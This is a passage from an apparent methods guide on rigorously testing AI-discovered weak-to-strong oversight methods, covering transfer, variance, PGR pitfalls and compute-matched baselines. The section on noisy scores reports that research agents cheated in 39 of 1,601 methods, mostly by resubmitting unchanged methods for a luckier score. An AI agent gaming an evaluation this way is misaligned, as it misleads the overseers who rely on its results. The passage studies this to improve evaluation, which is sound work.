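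The adjustment for chance matters because accurate models often agree even when they make mistakes independently. In a simplified version for yes-or-no questions, two models that are each right 80% of the time, and whose mistakes are unrelated, agree on 68% of questions. If they agree on 90% instead, their agreement is 22 percentage points above chance out of a possible 32, which gives a similarity of about 0.69.

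Models from one family share much of their training data, so they probably make more of the same mistakes than models from different families. If so, a method found using a student and supervisor from the same family may have had less to gain than it would with a mixed pair, and could score higher when tested on one. It could also score lower if it relies on the student and supervisor agreeing. The final supervisor is supposed to be a human, whose mistakes may not resemble those of a small language model, which is a good reason to include at least one mixed pair in the test.

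The team can measure similarity directly by comparing the answers that the supervisor and the gold-trained student give to the same questions, and it already has both sets from measuring the gap. If it records the overlap for each cell of the grid, it can check whether a change in PGR between families follows the change in similarity. If PGR doesn't follow similarity, the architecture or tokenizer is a more likely cause.

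### EM Posterior on Claude Sonnet 4

Wen and colleagues tested one discovered method, EM Posterior, at production scale. It had a PGR of 0.78 in the search. They applied it to Claude Sonnet 4 using Anthropic's own training systems and a dataset of preferences about how helpful chat replies are. Their best configuration gained 0.5 points on a held-out evaluation, which was within the noise.

They blame the student's first guesses, which EM Posterior uses to correct the supervisor's labels. On the production data, Claude Sonnet 4's guesses only slightly favoured one reply over the other, which wasn't enough to correct much.

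Slight preferences are useless here, as a change to the earlier example shows. In that example, the student's 80% confidence in reply A was enough to overturn a label for B from a supervisor who is right 70% of the time. If the student gives A only 55%, A's weight is 0.55 × 0.3 = 0.165 and B's is 0.45 × 0.7 = 0.315. The method then puts the probability of B at about 0.66, compared with 0.70 from trusting the supervisor alone, so the student trains on almost the same labels as it would without the method.

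Wen and colleagues suspect that they failed to elicit the model's knowledge. They asked only for a one-letter choice between A and B, and didn't try letting the model reason first or comparing the probabilities it assigned to each reply. This is plausible, but the test can't confirm it because the model family, size, dataset and training software all changed together.

Two measurements that require no training would help to separate these explanations. One is how strong Claude Sonnet 4's first guesses are on HelpSteer, the data from the original search, and the other is how strong the Qwen student's are on the production data. If both models' first guesses are strong on HelpSteer and weak on the production data, the dataset is the likely cause. If Claude Sonnet 4's are weak on both, the problem lies with the model or with how the researchers questioned it.

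The 0.5-point gain is also hard to compare with other results because Wen and colleagues report neither a supervisor score nor a ceiling for this test. If these are percentage points of accuracy, the gain would add 0.025 to PGR when the gap between supervisor and ceiling is 0.20, and 0.25 when the gap is 0.02. The result still shows that a method can reach a PGR of 0.78 on one pair and produce no detectable gain on another.

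### The August methods on larger models

For each of their ten faults, Chen and colleagues tested the chosen method on a model 1.8 to 4.7 times as large as the one used in the search. They reran the training program on each larger model instead of carrying over the trained weights. Of the methods the agents proposed, 74% build training data from the target model's own outputs, so for those methods, moving to a larger model also changes the training data.

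The gains on the held-out benchmarks persisted on the larger models. In the Petri audits, the trained larger models were generally safer than their untrained versions, as was true of the small models. The Petri results are the stronger evidence, because the held-out benchmarks had already influenced the choice of which methods to report.

These tests vary model size, and they are evidence about new families only where the larger model comes from a different family. The size ratios don't show whether it does. For deception, the larger model was 4.5 times the size of the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model used in the search, which would fit either the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model or a similar-sized model from another developer. It is therefore safer to treat the results as evidence of transfer to larger models, not to new families.

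The study's searches covered five families because Chen and colleagues chose the target model separately for each fault, such as Gemma for deception and Olmo for social bias. This shows that the search procedure works with several families, but not that any one method does. Rerunning each of the ten winners on the other four small models would take 40 training runs of about half an hour each, or roughly 20 GPU-hours before scoring. The team would learn little from some of those runs, because a model that barely has a fault can't improve much.

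These experiments also had no weak supervisor, so they have no supervisor-student gap to widen. A 4.7-fold increase in size is small next to the range in Burns and colleagues' work, and a method that works across it may still fail when the student is far more capable than its supervisor.

Chen and colleagues ran separate searches on GLM-4-32B and Qwen2.5-72B. The results show that agents can improve a large model when they can tune on it, but they do not show that a method found on a small model would transfer.

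### When failure on a small model means little

Requiring a method to work at every scale could rule out good methods. The confidence loss, for example, would have done worse than plain training in a search that used only small students.

Yao and colleagues offer a theoretical reason for such failures. In their mathematical model, a student has to turn from its starting direction towards the correct one. Without pretraining, the two directions are almost at right angles, within about a degree of 90 when there are 10,000 dimensions. The student makes no real progress and ends up worse than its supervisor, even if it trains on gold labels. Pretraining brings the student close enough to the correct direction for training on weak labels to bring it closer, until the supervisor's errors stop the improvement.

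For three example functions, their proof guarantees success only if the student starts within 0.6 to 6.1 degrees of the right direction, but in their simulations up to about 50 degrees could be enough. With real language models, they found that weak-to-strong gains were absent early in pretraining and then appeared abruptly. A candidate method could therefore score nothing on a lightly trained student and do well on a later checkpoint of the same model.

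Scale matters for another reason in methods that use the student's untrained answers. Burns and colleagues found that prompting models without fine-tuning worked poorly at most sizes. With five solved examples in the prompt, the largest models became competitive with fine-tuned ones on many language tasks. But size alone doesn't ensure that a model's untrained answers are useful, as the attempt with Claude Sonnet 4 shows.

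A team can also excuse almost any failure by saying the method only works on capable models, so it should write down a measurable condition before the test. For EM Posterior, the team might predict a gain only where the student's untrained accuracy is higher than the supervisor's. The test then needs some cells that meet the condition and some that don't. If the method fails in cells that meet the condition, the team can't use that excuse.

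Failures on larger models should count more than failures on smaller ones, because future students will be larger. A method that works at 2 billion parameters but fails at 30 billion is a poor candidate for overseeing stronger models. The team may want a method that fails at 2 billion and works at 30 billion, but a search on small models will never find it.

The August study can't show how often this happens, because Chen and colleagues reran only the chosen methods on larger models. Those methods held up, but some of the methods that lost on the small models might have done better.

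Searching on large models avoids the problem but takes far more compute. The searches on the 32- and 72-billion-parameter models each ran twelve agents with eight GPUs apiece for a week, or about 16,000 GPU-hours, while each of the main searches needed at most 240 GPU-hours.

Another option that takes less compute is to check a sample of the rejected methods at the selection stage. If a search tries 150 methods on a 2-billion-parameter student, the team could run the top three and ten randomly chosen others on the 8-billion-parameter student. If training compute grows in proportion to model size, those 13 runs use as much compute as 52 small ones, about a third of what the search used. If the rankings at the two sizes roughly match, the small search was probably a fair guide. If some of the ten beat the top three, the team should search again with a larger student before it uses any of its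 test settings.

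## How many held-out settings are needed, and how to sum up their scores

Once a team has chosen which datasets, task types and model pairs to hold out, it has to decide how many settings to test and how to combine the scores. Both decisions depend on what the team wants to claim.

### One method, or the search that found it

A team needs to test a frozen method in many settings to support a claim that it will work in new ones. The team needs to run many separate searches, as in a rotation, to support a claim that its search procedure tends to find methods that transfer.

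The August study by Chen and colleagues mostly provides evidence about its discovery procedure, because its ten successes on held-out benchmarks come from ten different programs. The evidence for the deception method is one held-out benchmark, the Petri audits and results on one larger model, and the other nine successes add little to it.

The study also shows how unreliable it is to compare procedures with only one search each. Chen and colleagues reran the sycophancy search with parts of the agents' working environment removed. The full environment closed 23.3% of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score. The figure was 17.1% without the shared forum, 20.7% without internet access or a literature review, and 29.4% with a ready-made review but no internet. The last result is more likely due to luck than to any harm from internet access, because repeated runs of the same version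 differed by more than these versions did. Chen and colleagues call the ordering suggestive. They had stronger evidence that starting from a human researcher's idea made little difference, since 30 searches that did so reached about the same scores as 30 that didn't.

Agents that share results count as one search, not several. Wen and colleagues plotted nine rising curves, one per agent, but the agents shared findings and code, so the curves all come from one search.

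### Why more seeds can't replace more settings

A method's score varies between settings, and it also varies between seeds within a setting. Suppose a team tests a method in *n* settings with *m* seeds in each and averages all the scores. If the settings are independent of each other, the variance of that average is

variance of the mean = (setting variance) / n + (seed variance) / (n × m)

The standard error, which is the typical error of the average, is the square root of this.

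Suppose the standard deviation of PGR is 0.25 between settings and 0.10 between seeds. With 3 settings and 10 seeds each, the variance of the mean is 0.0625/3 + 0.01/30, or about 0.021, and the standard error is about 0.15. With 12 settings and one seed each, the variance is about 0.006 and the standard error about 0.08. The test with 12 settings is nearly twice as precise and takes 12 runs instead of 30. Adding seeds reduces only the second term, so with three settings the standard error stays above 0.14 however many seeds the team runs.

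Treating the 30 runs as independent would hide this, because the standard error would come out at about 0.04, less than a third of the true figure.

Psychologists have the same problem when participants respond to a sample of words or faces. Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2017), in *Experiments with More Than One Random Factor*, explain that researchers often average over the words or faces and analyse only the differences between participants, so the effects they report may not recur with other words or faces. Adding participants helps only up to a point. Suppose people respond to eight faces, four from each of two groups, and differences between the faces account for 30% of the variation in responses. By Judd and colleagues' formula, the chance of detecting a medium-sized difference between the two groups of faces never exceeds about 20%, however many people take part. In a test of an oversight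 method, settings correspond roughly to the faces and seeds to the participants.

*Replicating Studies in Which Samples of Participants Respond to Samples of Stimuli* argues that a replication should use a new but comparable sample of stimuli, and often a larger one. Likewise, a second team checking a discovered method should choose its own settings, because rerunning the first team's settings with new seeds would mostly reproduce the first team's results.

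The setting term matters because the team wants to predict scores in settings it hasn't tested. If the team only wants to know how a method does on its own three production datasets, the setting term drops out, and extra seeds are the right way to improve the estimate.

The setting term also shrinks when a team compares two methods in the same settings. Suppose a method scores 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 in three settings, and plain training on weak labels scores 0.7, 0.3 and −0.1. Both sets of scores vary a lot, but the method's advantage is 0.2 in every setting. For this comparison, the setting variance in the formula is the variance of the advantage, which is often much smaller than the variance of the scores.

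Choosing very similar settings also reduces the variance, but the results may not generalize. Judd and colleagues give the example of researchers who edit photographs of faces to remove facial hair and other peculiarities. Their results are more precise, but may not hold for unedited faces. The same applies to a team that tests only on balanced yes-or-no datasets.

### Finding out which source of variation matters most

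The formula above assumes that no two settings share a dataset or a model pair. In a crossed design, where the team runs every dataset with every pair, 12 settings may contain only six datasets and two pairs. But a crossed design also lets the team see where the variation comes from. The small example below uses made-up PGRs, each averaged over several seeds.

| | Pair 1 | Pair 2 | Dataset average |
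|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset A | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| Dataset B | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| Dataset C | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| Pair average | 0.62 | 0.45 | |

The dataset averages range from 0.20 to 0.85, while the pair averages differ by only 0.17, so the choice of dataset matters more here. The two also interact. Switching from pair 1 to pair 2 lowers the score by 0.10 on datasets A and B but by 0.30 on dataset C, so the method has a particular problem with pair 2 on dataset C.

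A mixed model, the statistical tool that Judd and colleagues recommend, estimates these sources of variance together. It needs at least two seeds in each cell to separate the interaction from seed noise, because with only one, an unusual score could come from either. The variance estimate for model pairs will also be rough if there are only two pairs.

With *a* datasets, *b* pairs and *m* seeds per cell, the variance of the overall average is

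(dataset variance) / a + (pair variance) / b + (interaction variance) / (a × b) + (seed variance) / (a × b × m)

Suppose the standard deviation is 0.20 for datasets and 0.10 for each of the other three sources. The total standard deviation across settings is then about 0.25, as in the earlier example.

| Design | Runs per method | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 6 datasets, 2 pairs, 3 seeds | 36 | 0.113 |
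| Twice the seeds | 72 | 0.112 |
| Twice the pairs | 72 | 0.099 |
| Twice the datasets | 72 | 0.094 |
| 12 settings that share no dataset or pair, 3 seeds | 36 | 0.073 |

Doubling the seeds barely helps. The last row is the most precise for the resources it uses because it contains 12 datasets and 12 pairs, but with that design a team can't tell whether a low score comes from the dataset or the pair. Using a small crossed grid for the selection settings and a more scattered set of test settings would give the team some of that precision and some ability to separate the two effects.

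### What a few scores can support

The two best-known transfer scores for the April search's best method, 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, average about 0.71. A 95% t-interval is the average plus or minus the standard error times a multiplier that depends on the number of scores. Here the standard error is 0.235 and the multiplier for two scores is 12.7, so the interval runs from −2.28 to 3.69. It is wide enough to include implausible average PGRs such as 3.69 because two scores give almost no information about how much the others would vary.

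Two similar scores would not have been much better, because two scores can easily fall close together by chance and make the interval look informative. For example, scores of 0.70 and 0.72 give an interval from 0.58 to 0.84.

The next table shows how adding settings helps. The third column uses the spreads of 0.25 and 0.10 with three seeds per setting. The last column applies when the method passes in every setting.

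| Test settings | Standard error | 95% interval, average plus or minus | Lower bound on pass rate if all pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.18 | 2.31 | 0.22 |
| 3 | 0.15 | 0.64 | 0.37 |
| 5 | 0.11 | 0.32 | 0.55 |
| 10 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.74 |
| 12 | 0.07 | 0.16 | 0.78 |
| 20 | 0.06 | 0.12 | 0.86 |
| 59 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.95 |

If a method would pass in a share *p* of all settings, its probability of passing in all *n* tested settings is *p* to the power *n*. When it does pass in all of them, the lower bound is the value of *p* that makes this probability 5%, which is 0.05 to the power 1/*n*. For three settings the bound is 0.37, so a method that passes in all three could still fail in more than half of the others. With ten settings, a single failure lowers the bound from 0.74 to 0.61.

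Going from 3 held-out settings to 10 or 12 helps a great deal, and each further setting helps less. A dozen settings are enough to estimate a method's average performance to within about 0.16, but far too few to show that the method rarely fails.

The bound also assumes that the test settings are a random sample of the settings people care about, and they almost never are. Chen and colleagues' ten passes, for example, came from selected settings. They accepted a fault and a model only if the untrained model scored between 0.05 and 0.9 on every safety benchmark for the fault, and each benchmark had at least 25 gradable samples. Among the models that qualified, they chose the one with the most room to improve. These rules are sensible for building a testbed, but they mean that the bound of 0.74 applies, at best, to well-measured faults in models with plenty left to fix, and only to the modest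 standard of beating an untrained model. For any single winning method, *n* is 1 on the held-out benchmark, so the bound is 0.05.

### Sixteen wins out of 21

Even with 21 datasets, the conclusion can depend on the statistical test. In EleutherAI's rerun of the confidence loss, the method won on 16 of the 21, but a paired t-test and a Wilcoxon signed-rank test gave only weak evidence for it (p = .135 and .079). The simpler sign test is more favourable. If the two training methods were equally good and each dataset were a coin flip, 16 or more wins would happen only about 1.3% of the time.

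The tests disagree because they use different information:

- The sign test counts wins and losses and ignores their size.
- The t-test compares the average gain with how much the gains vary between datasets.
- The Wilcoxon test ranks the 21 differences from smallest to largest, ignoring their signs, then checks whether the wins have higher ranks in total than the losses would by chance.

The Wilcoxon result implies that the five losses had an average rank of about 15 and the 16 wins an average rank of about 10. So the confidence loss won often, but its losses tended to be larger than its wins. The t-test result implies that the average gain was about a quarter of the standard deviation across datasets. A team would need roughly 100 datasets to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of that size with the same test.

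A team that must choose one training method for every dataset should care about the average, so the t-test fits its question better. The sign test suits someone who wants to know whether the method helps more often than not. In either case, the test should be chosen before anyone sees the scores, because choosing the test with the smallest p-value afterwards is another way of selecting a lucky result.

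All three tests also treat the datasets as independent, which isn't quite true because SciQ, a set of science questions, appears twice, once with supporting text and once without.

### When PGR misleads

Settings with a narrow gap between supervisor and ceiling can also distort an average of PGR, because small errors there change PGR a lot. With a gap of 0.02, an error of 0.01 in the student's measured accuracy changes PGR by 0.5. Errors of that size are normal, since the measured accuracy of a student that is right 70% of the time has a standard error of 0.01 even with 2,100 test examples.

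Errors in the other two scores also change PGR. An error in the ceiling changes it by the error times PGR divided by the gap, and an error in the supervisor's score changes it by the error times (1 − PGR) divided by the gap. At a PGR of 0.5 and a gap of 0.20, independent errors of 0.01 in all three scores combine to an error of about 0.06 in PGR.

Published error bars may leave out some of the variation. *Bayesian WeakS-to-Strong from Text Classification to Generation (2024)* reports a student accuracy of 0.775 ± 0.009 and a PGR of 0.421 ± 0.042. The ceiling is 0.898, which implies a gap of about 0.21 between supervisor and ceiling. Dividing 0.009 by 0.21 gives roughly the reported 0.042, so the PGR error bar seems to include only the student's variation and not the supervisor's or the ceiling's.

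PGR can take absurd values when the gap is very small. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (Le, Cao and colleagues, 2026) trained models to score chat replies, with a smaller model as supervisor. One student had a PGR of 1,537.5%, or about 15. A student that beat its supervisor by one percentage point would have a PGR that high only if the gap were less than a tenth of a point. Another student, trained with a different method on another dataset, had a PGR of about −13. The average of the two is 1.11, which looks like an almost perfect result.

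Sometimes the supervisor scores higher than the ceiling, so there is no gap to recover. *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment (2024)* reports results for Mistral-7B supervising Llama3-8B on four datasets. On two of them, the supervisor did better than the ceiling (0.894 to 0.891 on HellaSwag, for example), and the paper treats PGR as invalid there. The formula would still give a PGR of 2 to a student that scored 0.888 on HellaSwag, worse than both. On a third dataset, GSM8K, the gap was 0.010, so an error of 0.01 in the student's score would change PGR by 1.

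*Weak-to-Strong Reasoning (2024)* found that differences in PGR between weak supervisors gave no meaningful insight, and mainly reports accuracy. Accuracy avoids PGR's instability, but a five-point gain means more when the gap is six points than when it is thirty, so it is better to report both.

Le and colleagues report gains in accuracy points as well as PGR. They tested each trained student on datasets that neither it nor its supervisor had trained on, without rerunning the method there. Their Net Transfer Score is the student's gain over the supervisor on the new dataset, minus any loss on the original one. For example, a student trained on HelpSteer3 with a method called SEAM beat its supervisor by 9.95 points on another chat-preference dataset but was 15.67 points worse than its supervisor on HelpSteer3, giving a Net Transfer Score of −5.72.

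Counting wins on several such measures can make a test look larger than it is. Le and colleagues report that their method was best or tied in 41 of 60 comparisons, but these come from only 12 combinations of training dataset and model family. The Net Transfer Score also equals the plain gain whenever the student does no worse than its supervisor on the original dataset, which means many results count twice.

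A team can prevent most of these problems by setting a minimum gap between the supervisor's and ceiling's scores. If the gap is at least ten times the standard error of the accuracy scores, the error in a single PGR stays within about 0.1. The team should apply this rule using only those two scores, before it trains any student with the new method, and report which settings it dropped. EleutherAI dropped four datasets on which the supervisor, student and ceiling all scored above 0.999. Even so, one of its charts for other methods omits some points because their PGRs were so low.

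Another option is a pooled PGR, the total gain across settings divided by the total gap. Suppose the student gains 0.10 in a setting with a gap of 0.20, and loses 0.02 in a setting with a gap of 0.02. The two PGRs are 0.5 and −1, and their mean is −0.25. The pooled PGR is 0.08/0.22, or about 0.36. The pooled PGR is much more stable, but settings with wide gaps dominate it, so a method could fail on every setting with a narrow gap and barely change the result.

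### Averages, geometric means and worst cases

No single number can sum up how a method does across settings, because people want to know different things about it. The table shows made-up PGRs for three methods in six settings. A pass means a PGR above 0.2.

| | Method A | Method B | Method C |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGRs | 0.55, 0.6, 0.6, 0.6, 0.6, 0.65 | 0.9 five times, then −0.9 | 0.95 four times, then 0.05 twice |
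| Average | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| Median | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Geometric mean, zero if any score is zero or negative | 0.60 | 0 | 0.36 |
| Worst score | 0.55 | −0.9 | 0.05 |
| Settings passed | 6 of 6 | 5 of 6 | 4 of 6 |

Method C has the highest average and median. It is the best choice if the team can recognise the settings in which it does nothing and use another method there. Method A is safer if the team can't. The average alone doesn't distinguish A from B, although B does serious damage in one setting.

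The geometric mean that Chen and colleagues' agents optimised depends heavily on the weakest score. In one sycophancy run, the winning method closed 37.0% of the gap on one benchmark and 1.1% on another, and its overall score was 4.5%. A geometric mean suits a search, where the score should push agents to improve on every benchmark.

It works less well for a held-out test because of noise. Suppose a method does well in 11 settings and has a true PGR of 0.05 in the twelfth, with a standard deviation of 0.10 between seeds. In about three runs out of ten, the measured PGR in that setting will be zero or below, which makes the whole score zero. A reader who sees only the zero can't tell whether the method was harmful in every setting or slightly unlucky in one.

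The worst score matters for safety, but it tends to fall as a method is tested in more settings. If a method's PGR averages 0.6 with a standard deviation of 0.25 between settings, the worst of 3 settings will be about 0.39 on average, and the worst of 12 about 0.19. Worst scores are therefore comparable only between methods tested in the same settings. The lowest of many scores is also partly due to bad luck, and rerunning that setting with new seeds shows how much of the failure is real.

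### What to report, and what the test costs

Readers can calculate any summary they prefer if a team publishes the scores behind it. For each setting, they need the supervisor's score, the ceiling, the student's score before fine-tuning and its score after each kind of training, with the number of seeds and the spread between them. The team should add:

- the average PGR with a t-interval based on the number of settings, not the number of runs;
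- the average advantage over the best baseline in the same settings, with its own interval;
- the number of settings passed, using a definition of passing that the team wrote down beforehand;
- the worst setting by name, with a likely reason for the low score;
- the settings it dropped or couldn't run, and why.

If the team is making a claim about its search procedure, the intervals should be based on the number of searches. Suppose the winners' quality varies between searches with a standard deviation of 0.15. Testing one search's winner in 12 settings, with three seeds in each, gives a standard error of about 0.17 for the procedure. Testing the winners of four searches, each in three different settings, takes the same 36 test runs and gives about 0.11, although the three extra searches will probably use far more compute than the tests.

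A reasonable test of a single method might use 12 settings, three seeds and five training conditions: the weak supervisor, the student with plain training on weak labels, the student with the best existing method, the student with the discovered method, and the ceiling. That makes 180 training runs. Each run took less than two hours in the April study, so with models that small the test would take at most 360 hours. Wen and colleagues' search cost $18,000, or about $22 per agent-hour. At that rate, the test would cost less than $8,000, and probably much less, because the rate includes the cost of running the agents.

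Some methods take more runs to test. The April method that scored 0.93 combines 16 separately trained students, so each of its 36 runs is really 16, and the total rises from 180 to 720. If the retuning allowance lets the team try ten versions of the method in each setting, retuning adds another 120 runs, or 1,920 for the method with 16 students.

The same 180 runs could instead cover 18 settings with two seeds each, or 36 settings with one. With the spreads used above, and settings that share no dataset or pair, the standard error would fall from 0.074 to 0.061 with 18 settings or 0.045 with 36. Good settings are usually harder to find than computing time. Chen and colleagues, for example, inspected about 25 examples and 25 model responses by hand for every benchmark they considered. A team that has run out of trustworthy settings can use its remaining compute for more seeds, but three per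 setting is usually enough to measure the noise.

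## Matching compute between discovered methods and baselines

A discovered method can beat a baseline in every held-out setting just because it was trained for longer or tuned more carefully. Testing more settings and seeds won't reveal this, because the method has the same advantage in all of them. To rule it out, a team has to record the resources each method used and decide which of them must be equal.

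### Five costs to record

A simple ledger has five lines. Which lines have to match depends on the claim the team wants to make.

| Cost | What to record | "This method is better" | "This search beats human researchers" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | Agent-hours, human hours and training runs spent finding the method | Can differ | Must match |
| Selection | Runs spent choosing among finished methods | Can differ if the final score comes from fresh test settings | Must match |
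| Retuning | Configurations tried in each new setting, and the labels that guided the choice | Must match | Must match |
| Training | Computing time to produce one finished student, including every member of an ensemble | Must match | Must match |
| Inference | Computing time to answer one question | Must match | Must match |

Training compute is easy to miss because a method can train several models in what looks like one run. In the April search by Wen and colleagues, EM Posterior trains the student twice. The method that softens some of the labels trains four models, including two to produce cleaner labels, one to measure how much a student learns from each example, and the finished student.

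If a discovered method trains four models, the team can match its compute by training four students with the baseline and averaging their answers, or by training one student for four times as long. The team can try both on the selection settings and use the better one in the test.

### Whether the search should count

One argument for ignoring the search cost is that a team pays it once and can then use the method many times. The April search cost about $18,000, which is $18 per use if people train 1,000 students with the method it found. Existing methods also took human work to develop, and nobody adds that work to their scores. These are good reasons to ignore the search cost when the claim is only that a method is better, so the table allows search costs to differ.

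The argument fails if the method doesn't transfer. The best April method recovered 0.94 of the gap on mathematics but only 0.47 on code. If a team then runs a new search for each task, the compute for those searches belongs on the retuning line.

### Sixteen students against one

The April method that scored 0.93 averages the predictions of 16 students, each of which reads every pair of replies in both orders, so answering one question takes 32 passes through the model. Students trained with different seeds make partly different mistakes, so averaging usually helps any training method, and some of the 0.93 may come from the averaging alone.

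Wen and colleagues don't say whether their baselines used ensembles. The baselines' error bars show the standard error of the mean, which suggests that the researchers scored each run separately and averaged the scores. Averaging scores makes the estimate of performance more precise, but it doesn't improve the answers the way averaging predictions does.

Suppose the supervisor scores 0.60, the ceiling is 0.80, a single student with plain training scores 0.65, and the discovered 16-student ensemble scores 0.75. The PGR is 0.25 for plain training and 0.75 for the discovered method. If plain training and the ceiling also use 16-student ensembles, and their scores rise to 0.67 and 0.81, the PGRs become 0.33 and 0.71, so the discovered method's advantage shrinks from 0.50 to 0.38. The ceiling needs the ensemble too, because otherwise the method gets credit for an improvement that ensembling would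 also bring to training on gold labels.

Matching the ensembles would take 2,340 training runs instead of 720 in the earlier example of a test with 12 settings and three seeds. Using one ensemble per setting instead of three would cut this to about 800. Scoring each of the 16 students separately as well takes almost no extra compute and shows how well the method performs without averaging.

### The best of 150 noisy scores

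When 150 methods are equally good, the best score among them is about 2.65 standard deviations too high on average by luck alone, as in the earlier example. The figure is about 1.9 for the best of 20 and 1.0 for the best of four. Comparing the best of many agent methods with the best of a few human ones therefore favours the agents, even if neither group has had a better idea.

The inflation is smaller when the methods' true scores differ. If those scores have a standard deviation of 0.10 and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.05, the winner will score about 0.30 above the average method, with about 0.24 of that real and 0.06 from luck. If the methods were all equally good, the winner would lead by 0.13, all of it from luck.

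Agents can also seek this luck deliberately. Chen and colleagues confirmed cheating in 39 of the 1,601 methods from their August searches. In 26 of those cases, an agent had resubmitted an unchanged method hoping for a higher score, which one agent described as "a lottery on a fixed-quality model". One of these reruns reached the top three on its leaderboard.

The remedy is to rescore the top methods with fresh seeds. Rerunning the top ten three times each takes 30 runs, a fifth of the runs in a search that tested 150 methods once each. The new averages should exclude the original scores, because those scores were used to select the methods.

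New seeds don't remove luck in the choice of test questions. The August benchmarks averaged about 200 test examples, and a score near 50% has a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points at that size. If the rerun uses the same questions, a method that happened to suit them keeps its advantage. The team also needs fresh questions or the test settings.

### Baselines left at their defaults

A baseline run with its published hyperparameters is at a disadvantage against a method tuned for each new setting. Some of the best evidence on how much this matters comes from research on optimizers, the algorithms that update a model's weights during training.

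Kasimbeg, Khaled and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms*, tried 100 configurations of each of four optimizers on nine training tasks. They scored each configuration by how quickly it reached a target level of performance, using a projected time for some runs that missed the target. They then compared the best single configuration for all nine tasks with the best configuration for each task. The table shows the results for two of the optimizers, Muon and NAdamW. Higher scores mean faster training.

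| | Muon | NAdamW |
|---|---|---|
| One configuration for all tasks | 0.927 | 0.989 |
| Best configuration for each task | 1.973 | 1.509 |

NAdamW is slightly ahead of Muon when both optimizers use a single configuration, and Muon is well ahead when both are tuned for each task. Tuning only one optimizer makes that one look faster. Muon looks about twice as fast as NAdamW if only Muon is tuned, and NAdamW looks about 60% faster than Muon if only NAdamW is tuned.

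Even a careful comparison can have a milder mismatch in tuning. *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* (2026) compares LoRA, a common fine-tuning method, with a method that learns a few prompt tokens, on detecting objects in 20 kinds of image. Both score 14.2. But the researchers chose the number of tokens separately for each kind of image, while they used one LoRA size for all 20, the best of the six they tried. LoRA might have scored higher if its size had also been chosen for each kind. They also caution that these are single runs and that scores vary by 20–28% between seeds.

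In weak-to-strong work, the ceiling needs tuning as well. If the supervisor scores 0.60 and the student 0.75, a ceiling of 0.80 gives a performance gap recovered (PGR) of 0.75. If tuning raises the ceiling to 0.83, the PGR falls to 0.65. In the 12-setting test, trying ten configurations per setting for the discovered method adds 120 runs. Doing the same for the two baselines and the ceiling adds another 360, which brings the total to 660.

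### Random search as a control

Even if the discovered method and the baseline get equal retuning in the test settings, the discovered method has already benefited from 150 rounds of feedback. To check whether the search found a better idea or only better hyperparameters, a team can give the baseline the same number of attempts. The team runs plain training on weak labels with 150 random combinations of learning rate, training length and other hyperparameters, and scores each combination in the search settings. The best one then goes through the same selection and test as the discovered method. If the two do about equally well, the search mostly found good hyperparameters.

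The second-placed entry in the 2026 optimizer results was a version of AdEMAMix, which adds a slow-moving average of past gradients to AdamW, a standard optimizer. The entry phased in the added average over 500,000 steps, but the tasks lasted only about 8,000 to 113,000 steps, so the average had almost no effect. Kasimbeg and colleagues conclude that the entry was in effect a well-tuned AdamW. It scored 0.519, while a version that properly used the added average scored 0.246 and came twelfth out of 13. A random search over AdamW's hyperparameters might have exposed this, as would rerunning the entry with the added average switched off.

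Chen and colleagues ran a related control on sycophancy, repeating the search with agents restricted to plain supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce example answers. After 150 methods, the unrestricted search had closed 23.3% of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score. The restricted search had closed 2.9% when agents could build any training data and 6.0% when they could use only public data. The restricted search with free choice of data eventually tried more methods than any of the others and still finished last. This suggests that the number of attempts doesn't explain the difference, although each figure comes from a single search and results for sycophancy vary a lot between searches.

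### Expected best score at each budget

Comparing two methods at one tuning budget can mislead if users will have a different one. Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019), in *Show Your Work*, propose plotting the expected best score against the number of configurations tried. A team runs a random search once, then calculates what the best score would have been on average with a smaller budget. For a budget of *n* configurations, the formula is

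expected best = sum over scores *v* of *v* × [P(score ≤ *v*)^*n* − P(score < *v*)^*n*]

Suppose four configurations have PGRs of 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.7, and the budget is two random draws with replacement. The chance that both draws are at most 0.4 is (3/4)², or 9/16, and the chance that both are below 0.4 is (2/4)², or 4/16. The chance that the best draw is 0.4 is therefore 5/16. The chances for 0.2, 0.3 and 0.7 are 1/16, 3/16 and 7/16, so the expected best is 0.50. With a budget of one, the expected best is the average, 0.40.

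The formula gives a slightly low estimate because it allows the same configuration to be drawn twice. Averaging over the six pairs of different configurations gives 0.53. Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020) show in *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work* that the original estimate is biased downward, and they derive an unbiased alternative.

These curves can cross. Dodge and colleagues compared logistic regression with a neural network on text classification, using 50 configurations of each. Logistic regression, the simpler model, had the higher expected score for budgets of up to about 10 configurations, and the neural network did better beyond that. In the 2026 optimizer results, DiLoCo was best with up to five configurations because only 1% of its configurations did very badly, compared with 70% or more for the others. Muon and NAdamW overtook it at larger budgets.

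Oversight methods need a modified version of the curve, because a user with no gold labels can't pick the configuration with the highest PGR. For each budget, the team should instead use the weak labels to pick a configuration, record its PGR, and average over many random draws. This curve can fall as the budget grows, because with more attempts the team is more likely to pick a student that copies the supervisor's mistakes.

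The formula assumes the configurations are independent random draws, so it doesn't apply to the 150 methods from an agent search, where later methods build on earlier ones. For an agent search, a team can plot the best score so far, but it needs several searches to see how much the curve varies.

### AlgoPerf as a working model

*Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms* (2023) introduced AlgoPerf, the benchmark behind the 2026 optimizer results. AlgoPerf requires entrants to account for all the tuning their algorithm needs, which gives an advantage to algorithms that are easier to tune. An algorithm's score depends on how quickly it trains several models to a set target on the same hardware. The score doesn't count the effort that went into designing the algorithm, so it reflects the method rather than the team behind it.

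Kasimbeg, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating Neural Network Training*, describe the two sets of rules in the first competition:

- Under external tuning, entrants supply one range of hyperparameters for all tasks. The organisers try five configurations on each task and keep the fastest. They do this five times with different seeds and take the median.
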